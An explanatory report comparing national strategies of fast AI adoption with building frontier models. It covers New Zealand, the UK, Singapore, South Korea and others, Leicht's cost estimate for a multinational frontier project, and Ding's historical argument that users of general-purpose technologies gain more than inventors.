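# National strategies of fast AI adoption, compared with building frontier models

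## What does it mean for a country to adopt AI fast rather than build frontier models?

A fast-adopter strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a national plan to gain mainly from using AI sooner and more widely than other countries, while companies elsewhere build the models. A frontier-developer strategy is a national or joint plan to build models that match the best in the world. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 such models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers close behind. Every other government has to decide how to respond to a technology that its own companies do not lead.

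Adoption here means the use of AI by people, firms or public bodies. Its breadth is how many of them use it, and its depth is how much of their work depends on it. A minister who promises "fast adoption" could mean either. Adoption is broad but shallow if most adults use chatbots just for recipes and holiday plans, whereas a country where only three banks have rebuilt their back offices around AI has deep but narrow adoption.

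### The layers of the AI supply chain

AI reaches its users through five layers, and a country can be strong in one of them and absent from the next.

The lowest layer is chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The most powerful chips are in short supply, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*, and American export controls (government rules that restrict supplying goods, software or services to foreigners) limit who can buy them. The next layer is data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool the chips. They provide compute, the computing power that a developer needs to train a model and that anyone needs to run it. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's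 data-centre capacity, including sites far from the United States.

The third layer is the models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. The fourth layer is applications, which turn models into products. *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the country's business ministry, MBIE, lists several local application makers, including Halter, which combines AI with wearable devices for cattle, and Toku, which analyses eye scans for signs of heart and kidney disease. Companies can do this kind of work without a frontier model of their own. The last layer is the users. A fast-adopter strategy is a bet that a country can buy the lower layers from abroad and still collect most of the economic gain in the top two.

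How a country gets its models matters as much as who makes them. Most American frontier models are hosted, meaning that they run on the provider's computers and users reach them over the internet. The customer needs no special hardware and gets each improvement immediately, but the provider can withdraw the service. GovInsider calls this the "off switch" and describes a 2026 US government directive that denied non-Americans access to two of Anthropic's models.

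An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but open weights don't reduce users' dependence on chips. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released on 17 July 2026, is open-weight, and analysts put its performance close to that of the best American models. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, they take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of any single AI chip, so running the model requires a lot of scarce and usually imported hardware.

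### The official aims of New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Singapore

New Zealand, the last OECD member to publish an AI strategy, has stated the choice most plainly. Its July 2025 strategy "deliberately emphasises AI adoption and application rather than foundational AI development", where foundational development means making the large general-purpose models on which others build. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment said such models take huge capital investment, "often hundreds of millions of dollars", and global-scale data that large technology companies mostly control. Strong network effects and economies of scale also favour big economies and corporations. The ministry argued that New Zealanders would do better as "sophisticated adopters" who quickly find, adapt and deploy what others have made. They would get the productivity gains without waiting for a local industry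 to mature, and could put their own effort into niches such as farming and health care.

The ministry still expects research institutions to go on developing AI, and it praised Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation that made a speech recognition model for the Māori language. In one survey it cites, 68% of New Zealand's small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, whereas 38% of such firms in Australia said they were not planning to adopt it. The survey questions differed somewhat, but the ministry concluded that New Zealand's uptake lagged, so adopting fast there first means catching up.

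It is unclear whether the aim will outlast the government that set it. MBIE's *Uptake focus*, a web page that repeats the strategy's central passage, was still online in June 2026. In the November 2026 election, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's three-party coalition won 65 of Parliament's 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026). To stay in power, the coalition needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party, and another election may follow if the talks fail. Luxon expected the talks to be "challenging", according to The New Indian Express' *New Zealand PM Luxon loses majority, centrists now kingmakers* (2026). As of late November, the strategy was still in place, but the next government had not been settled. The cost of living dominated the campaign, so the result is little evidence of what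 voters think of AI policy.

The British goal is more ambitious and rests on a different argument. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, said that in January 2026, as technology secretary, she had announced the aim of making Britain the fastest-adopting AI country in the G7, which also includes the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. She drew on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which most sectors use and which prompt further inventions in them. She argued that the countries that gain most from each one are those that "adopt it the broadest and the deepest", whoever made the original discovery. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, had made AI and innovation one of her three big choices for the economy in March, in the Mais Lecture, a prominent address on economic policy. At the June summit she repeated the G7 goal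 and said that "adoption is where the biggest gains lie" (Reeves, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*).

New Zealand's argument depends on the high cost of building frontier models, so it would weaken if they became cheap to make. Kendall's argument would still hold, because it concerns where the gains fall. However, her target fits that argument only loosely, since she praised breadth and depth of adoption but set a goal for speed. The G7 is also an easy group to lead, because it does not include Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or South Korea.

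Six weeks after the summit, both ministers were out of office. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) contrasted Burnham's priorities, including the cost of living and social care, with Starmer's focus on growth that would depend partly on AI.

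The new ministers speak about AI differently. In October, Narayan called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Twelve days later he added, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget that followed put more than £700 million into AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman (*Budget 2026*, 2026).

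Adoption remains British policy in December 2026. HM Treasury expects the same package to help drive it across businesses and public services. Officials updated the web page for the sector-by-sector plans from the June summit, Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), as recently as 16 November. Narayan also joined a discussion of how businesses can move from ambition to practical use, which the think tank Re:State held at the Labour Party's conference (*From ambition to action*), and he wrote a foreword to the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026). It is much less certain that "fastest in the G7" is still the target, since the politicians who set it have gone and their successors emphasise safety and home-grown capability. Even enthusiasts disagree about whether to aim for speed. Raoul Ruparel of Boston Consulting Group titled his essay in the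 British Chambers of Commerce collection "Depth over speed".

Singapore turned to adoption after developing SEA-LION, a large language model for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. According to GovInsider, it then concluded that competing with larger countries on raw compute would be a distraction. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in May 2026 that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI". The government instead offers the country as a place to test and deploy AI at scale. It gives priority to connectivity and logistics, advanced manufacturing, health care, and finance, which together make up more than 40% of the economy. In October, *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) described a further move from pilot projects to wide use by companies, along with an effort to secure resilient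 access to compute.

Singapore still held that position on 27 November, when the head of the Singapore Economic Development Board's Korean office told an audience in Seoul that the country is not a suitable environment for developing frontier models, according to the Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. Of the three official aims, this one has the clearest recent confirmation.

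### From adopter to developer

Few countries buy all of their AI or build all of it. Most middle powers (countries with real economic and state capacity that do not build frontier models) buy most of their AI and make some of it. Their governments often describe the domestic part as sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or services that the country controls, though the degree of control varies a great deal.

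The UAE shows that a country can both use AI heavily and build its own models. It ranks first in Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use generative AI, and it has developed the Falcon family of models. The Emirati company G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi. The country's AI development is still only partly sovereign, because the chips and several of the partners are American.

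The UK was funding domestic AI firms while its ministers talked about adoption. In the speech where she repeated the G7 goal, Reeves said the government's Sovereign AI Unit had already made three equity investments, and she announced support for British chip companies. 김 puts the fund behind this effort at £500 million and describes a separate scheme in which the state becomes an early customer of British AI start-ups. Britain also hosts frontier research by Google DeepMind, which began in London but belongs to an American company.

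South Korea is closest to the developer end. Its government wants it to be one of the world's top three AI powers. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly approved a science ministry budget for 2027 that sets aside 9.4 trillion won for AI, roughly £5.5 billion at 김's exchange rate. The money is for Korean models, computing infrastructure and bringing AI into industry. South Korea's plan therefore includes adoption too, and it differs from New Zealand's in what the government intends to build alongside it.

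The table sets these countries beside three others that 김 discusses, in order of population.

| Country | People (approx.) | What it builds | Where the emphasis lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5 million | Niche applications, a few specialised models | Adoption |
| Singapore | 6 million | SEA-LION, a regional language model | Deployment in four sectors |
| UAE | 11 million | Falcon models, very large data centres | Use and infrastructure together |
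| South Korea | 52 million | General-purpose models, compute | A place among the top three AI powers |
| France | 69 million | Mistral AI's models | Pooling compute with other European firms |
| UK | 69 million | Chip design, AI start-ups | Adoption, with growing weight on domestic firms |
| Japan | 123 million | Sawara, a model that Sakana AI is developing | Models for manufacturing and defence |
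| India | Over 1.4 billion | 20 state-backed model projects | Models for Indian languages and industry |

### Why the size of the economy matters

New Zealand, Singapore and the UAE are the only small economies in the table. The British economy is about fifteen times the size of New Zealand's. Size matters because training a model costs the same whether five million people use it or five hundred million. If training costs $500 million, which is within the range MBIE had in mind, that comes to about $94 per New Zealander and $7 per Briton. A developer has to pay again for each new generation of models to stay at the frontier. By contrast, the cost of using someone else's model rises with the number of users and how much they use it, so a small country pays a small bill and has no disadvantage per head.

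A larger country also has more engineers to hire and a bigger home market where it can recover its spending. Joint projects can give smaller countries some of these advantages. When Mistral AI and ASML agree to secure compute for advanced models together, they spread the fixed cost over customers in more than one country.

Whether a country builds frontier models depends on its capital as well as its size. The UAE has only about twice New Zealand's population, but it builds them because it has the capital to attract foreign partners. Singapore's approach would not be easy for other small states to copy. GovInsider recommends its steps as "easily replicable", but the same article places Singapore among the countries rich in capital, talent and computing infrastructure.

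The three governments that stress adoption are therefore giving up different things. If New Zealand had not chosen to adopt AI quickly, it would most likely have adopted it slowly, since it could not easily have built a frontier model of its own. Britain, whose economy is more than twice the size of South Korea's, could put far more public money into models if it chose to, so building them is a real alternative to adoption.

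## What would a small economy pay to build a frontier model, and what would it get?

The $94 per New Zealander would cover only one training run. Reaching the frontier and staying there costs far more, because a developer also has to run experiments, hire scarce researchers, secure data centres and start again whenever rivals release something better. In his June 2026 essay *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht estimated that a project shared by several allied democracies would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. If New Zealand paid for it alone, that would be about $94,000 per person.

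Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the essay just after the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5. Leicht doubts governments will ever fund the project, and expects some readers to take the essay as an argument that the idea is absurd. The itemised cost estimate is useful either way, because anyone can check it.

### What the money would buy

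| Item | $ billion | Leicht's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions, dividends for people who lose out |
| Staff | 65 | 7 founders, 150 senior researchers, about 3,000 others |
| Rented computing | 25 | To start work before the data centres open |
| Existing AI firms | 25 | Buying roughly half of the members' AI sector |
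| Power | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and generation |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding help for the first 18 months |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Computing makes up more than 60% of that, so the estimate depends mainly on the number of chips, which are "Blackwell-class", or comparable to the generation that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Leicht guesses that the project would need as much computing as one large American lab has scheduled, because it would serve few customers at first but do more research. Leicht claims no expertise in chips or data centres and warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot", but trusts the order of magnitude.

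Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published four months later, suggests that the order of magnitude is right. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Those contracts also cover the computers that serve paying customers, so a reasonable guess for a research project is about half as much. However, Anthropic mostly rents, and its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. A newcomer that rented would also need less cash at the start, but it would depend on its suppliers, the largest of which are American.

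Three million chips would be a huge order for these countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the computing capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States as the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip. Leicht's project would need about 38 times that number of faster chips. The 79,000 figure comes from a database of known computing clusters, so the true total is higher.

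The power demand alone rules out most small countries as sole hosts. If the data centres drew 5.5 gigawatts around the clock, they would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 44 that New Zealand generates. Leicht's $3 billion for electricity would cover about one year of that use at $62 a megawatt-hour. That amount looks low for a four-year project, even one that starts slowly, but tripling it would add only about 1% to the total cost.

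The staff cost estimates are also rough. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, yet four years at those rates come to less than $5 billion. The 3,000 other staff would cost $40 billion, or about $3.3 million per person per year. Leicht sets pay so high because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value, as American labs do, and would have to match their value in cash. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving those labs.

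Leicht's estimate does not list data as a cost. Most of the text used to train frontier models is public, according to Abecassis and colleagues, but the most expensive data comes from experts who write and label examples, and companies usually keep it private. A new project would have to commission its own or buy a licence. The estimate does include the $80 billion of political compensation, which would buy public consent rather than pay for building the model. Leicht notes that some governments are already considering parts of this compensation for other reasons.

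Most of these costs recur. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster of computers from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolated from past growth and urged caution about the results. The figures cover one run and one cluster, but a leading lab may take on several such projects in a year. Leicht expects a new frontier model to help its owners for about three months before rivals move ahead.

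In an interview with Tom Reed recorded on 19 June 2026, Leicht expected the cost to grow by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait. At that rate, a project that began in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

Even the full sum would buy only a chance of success. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if things go well. But the essay also describes rich American companies that have struggled to keep up: Elon Musk's xAI rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and Meta's AI lab suffers from internal conflict. Abecassis and colleagues attribute Meta's trouble partly to a shortage of leading researchers, although the company has plenty of computing power and data.

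### The bill as a share of national income

Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. The table compares it with approximate economic output in 2025.

| Economy | Yearly GDP | Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | Yearly cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $260 billion | 190% | 48% |
| Singapore | $570 billion | 88% | 22% |
| G7 without the United States | $21 trillion | 2.4% | 0.6% |

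New Zealand and Singapore could not pay for this alone, even if the estimate were ten times too high. New Zealand would still have to spend almost 5% of its GDP every year. The six large economies could afford it together. Leicht told Reed that $500 billion "isn't actually that much money" for such a group, if all of them took part.

A small country could buy a share of a joint project. Leicht considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and together they produce roughly $25 trillion a year. If New Zealand joined them and everyone paid in proportion to GDP, it would pay about $5 billion over four years, or 0.5% of its GDP a year. What it would get is less clear. Leicht would offer New Zealand cooperation but no founding seat, and would let countries outside the core pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights. New Zealand would then have a firmer claim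 to a frontier model than an ordinary customer, but little say over how the project developed it.

### Cheap training runs in an expensive programme

The best evidence that building a frontier model has become cheaper comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better training algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

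Renting enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, or $26 per New Zealander, which New Zealand's government could afford. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs commonly achieve around 40% of that, so the job would take about 70 million chip-hours at $2 each. The largest models may need more. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment under backslashN's post, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold.

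The price of the final run is a poor guide to the price of the programme, because the final run is cheap only for a developer that already knows how to do it. Finding better algorithms means testing many ideas, most of which fail, and every test uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

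A newcomer with as much research labour as a leading lab but a tenth of its compute for experiments would make about 35% as much progress (0.1^0.45). To keep pace, it would need six to seven times the leader's labour, from people or AI agents. The exponents are one researcher's assumption, but a developer would still need experiments under any reasonable exponents. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

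A newcomer can't simply copy the results. Anthropic has not published details of the new algorithms in each Claude model or how much each one helped, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Leicht's plan relies on hiring people who know such methods, which Leicht describes as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. This hiring may soon work less well, because labs are dividing their secrets among separate teams. AI agents also now do much of the coding, and Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

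Meanwhile the frontier is moving faster. METR, an independent monitoring group, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the central estimate holds, the frontier will advance as far during a two-year catch-up project as it would have in four years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research compute, which makes money for chips look more important.

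Anthropic's accounts show that a single training run is a small part of a lab's spending. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), enough for more than 60 runs at $140 million each. Much of this went on serving customers, though, so the total overstates the cost of development.

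Those customers also cover the developer's costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, and Tully reported an expected stock-market value of $1.8–2.0 trillion. A public project that reached the frontier and found customers could therefore repay its members, who would own it. That is a serious argument for building, but the members would have to commit the money years before they knew whether anyone would buy the product. Leicht expects the members to subsidise the model at first and perhaps to steer their own companies towards using it, which would hurt those companies if it were worse than competing models.

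Better algorithms will let a country match this year's best models in two years' time at a much lower cost, using far fewer operations than their developers did. It will still be behind, because those developers will have used the same improvements to build better models.

### What cheaper national models can do

Several countries have built less ambitious models for a tiny fraction of Leicht's sum. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of 10²⁶. The computing would cost roughly $10 million at the same rental price, excluding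 staff, data preparation and earlier experiments.

For that money the Swiss got Apertus, a model that anyone can inspect because its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. In the developers' tests, it roughly matched a Meta model of the same size released more than a year earlier on general language understanding, but was much weaker at mathematics and coding. Apertus is useful to a university or public office that has to know what went into a model, but it can't replace a frontier model for difficult work.

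Singapore spent less by starting from other developers' work. In 2023 its government announced S$70 million for a national language-model programme that includes SEA-LION. The team trained its first models from scratch, then switched to further training open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This makes the models work better in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese at low cost, but the general abilities of each new SEA-LION model come largely from the foreign model it is built on.

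India's Sarvam, by contrast, adapted a model from the French company Mistral for Indian languages in 2025, and in early 2026 presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained itself on government-subsidised chips. The wider Indian programme had chosen 20 of 506 proposals by August 2026, 김 reported. Twelve are for large models that handle more than text, and eight for small models that cost less to run. Many Indian companies and public services may get more from a cheap model that works in their customers' language than from a more capable one that they can't afford to use widely.

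The UAE came closer to the top in September 2023, when its Falcon 180B led a prominent public ranking of open models, but newer models overtook it within months. The training run took about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Falcon shows that a small rich country can build a competitive open model, but would have to retrain constantly to keep its lead.

South Korea's programme is more demanding. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to share about 530 billion won of support and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The teams compete in rounds, and in January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, whose entry reused part of a Chinese model. LG's K-EXAONE did best in that round. It scored 32 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, when the best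 American model scored about 50. That is about 64% of the leader's score, although the index measures usefulness only roughly, and later Korean models may have come closer. Even if South Korea spent its entire 2027 AI budget of 9.4 trillion won on models, that would pay for less than a tenth of one year of Leicht's project.

Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere sit between these national efforts and the American labs. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, and Canada's government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing. Both sell to companies and governments that want to keep their data on their own machines. The Japanese company Sakana AI is pursuing the same market with its planned model, according to 김. Abecassis and colleagues cite Mistral as proof that clever design can bring a developer near the frontier for less money, but Leicht thinks that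 neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close, and that leading researchers would not join a project that looked like a continuation of either.

These scores come from different tests and dates, so they can't be used to rank the models. For tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can get a model that handles its languages well, engineers who know how to train one, and software that no foreign supplier can withdraw. It can't get the best available performance at that price, and it has to keep paying to keep the model useful. Scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change the balance, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*, because five American companies were expected to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone.

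### Building together

Joint development would let several countries share the fixed cost of training. Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a blueprint for this through the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. They compare four ways for a middle power to get advanced AI: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion, or forming a partnership with other countries. They conclude that only a partnership would combine frontier performance with independence at an affordable cost. Their conclusion rests on their own ratings of the four options, and they advocate a partnership.

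Members of the partnership would pool computing, researchers and data. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and each country could contribute money, machines or staff and receive rights to the resulting models in return. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is one precedent for sharing costs this way, and the aircraft maker Airbus is a precedent for joint ownership. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. Even if the partnership failed to build a frontier model, its members would still have trained people, data sets and data centres.

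Abecassis and colleagues give a figure of tens of billions for infrastructure, far below Leicht's $500 billion. The gap is partly because they leave out the computers that would serve users. It is also because they want the partnership to look for new methods and doubt that it needs to match American spending. They point to more than €20 billion of EU commitments, including five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. Together, the gigafactories would have about a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks necessary. Leicht thinks the search for new methods is unlikely to succeed, because a lab with more computing power and talent would probably find them first.

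Kaplan's disclosure partly supports the blueprint's case. It shows how much good algorithms can save, but Anthropic found its algorithms with far more computing power than the partnership would have. A cheap route to the frontier remains possible, but nobody outside the United States and China has demonstrated one yet.

Talent may also be harder to pool than the blueprint suggests. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in California. The partnership would have many people to approach, but it is unclear how many would accept.

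Finance is the first political obstacle. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, since the project has no clear market for its model and no clear way to repay the money. Support could also fade as AI becomes less popular with voters. Leicht would require members to commit most of their money in a form they could not reclaim if they left.

The supply of chips is a harder problem, because money alone doesn't solve it. Both plans depend on American processors, so even a successful partnership would not make its members fully independent. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but the US government might not, having just decided that foreigners should lose access to a powerful model, and it could block the sale with export controls. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a chip cutoff by withholding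 things that American AI needs, such as ASML's chip-making machines. The threat might work, but it would use up most of these countries' bargaining power, and carrying it out would damage their own exporters.

The United States could also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht mentioned tariffs, intelligence sharing and European security to Reed. It could also win over members one at a time by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. For this reason, Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join reliably. Without those three countries, the group would lose most of its chip-making expertise outside the Netherlands and much of its AI talent.

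Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers jointly pay for an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Leicht objects that such a model would be useless if frontier models became decisive and foreigners lost access to them, and unnecessary if foreigners kept access. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that its all-or-nothing reasoning could become a case for doing nothing.

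Leicht's objection is weaker for intermediate cases, where access is normally open but a supplier sometimes interrupts it or raises the price. A model that is several months old could then keep most services running and give its owners some bargaining power. For that purpose, though, the partnership's model would have to be better or more trustworthy than the open-weight models a country can already download for free.

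## Why might users of a technology gain more than its inventors?

A country that leaves frontier models to others gives up the profits from selling them, in the belief that most of the gain goes to users. Kendall cited history to support this belief when she defended Britain's G7 goal. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the fullest version of the historical argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He asked why economic leadership has passed from one great power to another after big technological changes. He concluded that the winner was the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if others had led in inventing it.

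### Three industrial revolutions

Ding wrote against the older leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries and collecting near-monopoly profits while they are young. Under that theory, the gains should come soon after the invention and in a handful of industries, whereas under Ding's they should come decades later and almost everywhere. The two theories also favour different kinds of education, because a country needs brilliant scientists to dominate a new industry but a great many ordinary engineers to spread a technology.

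In Britain, productivity and industrial output began to rise sharply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding therefore credits the slow spread of machines and factories through many trades, and the mechanics who installed them. Some of those mechanics learned at night lectures, Ding writes in his reply to other scholars' reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

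Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists, but the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries.

Japan in the 1980s is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, so on the leading-sector view Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. Ding argues that American firms used computers in far more of the economy, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers.

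Even if Ding is right about all three cases, they fit a fast-adopter strategy imperfectly. Britain invented much of the machinery it spread, and the United States was a leading inventor of both electrical equipment and computers. The cases show that inventing a technology is not enough to lead the world economy, but they don't show that a country can do well without inventing anything. They also concern only great powers, although Ding also studied computerisation statistically across a wider range of countries. A fast-adopter strategy for New Zealand needs a weaker claim than the one about great powers, since the country wants to become richer, not to overtake others.

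### What historians and political scientists dispute

The timing of the American lead is a problem for the claim that machine tools put the United States ahead of Britain. *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004) calculates output per worker by sector back to 1840. American manufacturing workers already produced more than twice as much as British ones between 1840 and 1860. The ratio then fell slightly, to nearly two to one, for the rest of the century. If machine tools had been the cause, the lead should have widened.

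For the economy as a whole, American output per worker was about 95% of the British level in both 1840 and 1870, and it moved clearly ahead only in the 1890s. Broadberry and Irwin attribute this to a catch-up in services and to workers leaving the land. In 1849 the average American worker produced about $286 a year and the average farm worker about $168, so the national average rose as people moved to other work. Germany overtook Britain in much the same way, as Broadberry (1998) found in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*

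This weakens Ding's account of machine tools more than the general idea that diffusion matters. The share of Americans working in industry also rose, and mechanised factories may have created the jobs that drew people off farms. Broadberry argues in *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000* that services improved because firms adopted high-volume, low-margin methods. The spread of a better way to organise work is also a kind of diffusion. AI mostly does office work, so the history of services may be a better guide to it than the history of manufacturing.

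The Japanese case may have a simpler explanation. David Kang, a reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, argues that a country with so many fewer people than the United States was never likely to match its economy, and that Japan stagnated because it avoided reform. Japan's economy grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP at 71%. But Japan had about half as many people, so at 85% per head its total GDP would have been only about 40% of the American level. The two figures must use different exchange rates. Kang's argument is therefore stronger, although population alone doesn't explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up.

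Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Steam, electricity and computers are on its list of general-purpose technologies because they succeeded. In the 1950s many governments would have added nuclear power, and a country that had reorganised its economy around it would have been disappointed. Ding answers that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. AI looks like a strong candidate on any such test, but nobody chose the historical examples that way. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see a similar problem in how Ding treats countries, since he infers which training systems worked partly from knowing which countries won.

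Drezner also doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose rewards arrive decades later, and Britain's quick change of ministers supports him.

### How much innovators keep

The economic argument doesn't depend on who overtook whom. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators as extra profit. He used data on productivity and profits across the whole American non-farm business sector since the Second World War, rather than tracing individual inventions. If innovators kept most of the savings from their innovations, their profits would jump whenever productivity rose quickly. If competitors copied them, prices would fall and buyers would benefit instead.

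Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports. They start with about 7% of the gain, and that share then shrinks by around 20% a year as rivals catch up, while the benefit to society continues. A discount rate of about 9% a year, after allowing for growth, reproduces the result:

share kept = 7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

Nordhaus used the estimate to question the dot-com boom. In one example, the new internet and computer businesses made up 5% of the economy, and their productivity growth rose from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If their owners had kept 90% of the gain, the businesses would have become $6 trillion more valuable, close to the actual rise in their stock-market value by 2000. Investors had priced them as if competition would take almost none of the gain from their owners. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index then lost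 more than three-quarters of its value.

The 2.2% figure understates what an inventing country gets, because it covers only the extra profits. The country also gets well-paid jobs, tax revenue and engineers who go on to found other companies. Most of the users in Nordhaus's data were Americans, so the United States also gained as a user. For a country deciding whether to build, the estimate shows that the profits it would forgo by not building have usually been small compared with the benefits of use.

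### Late arrival and shallow use

Whether a country receives those benefits depends on how it uses the technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They distinguished how long a technology took to reach each country from how intensively the country eventually used it.

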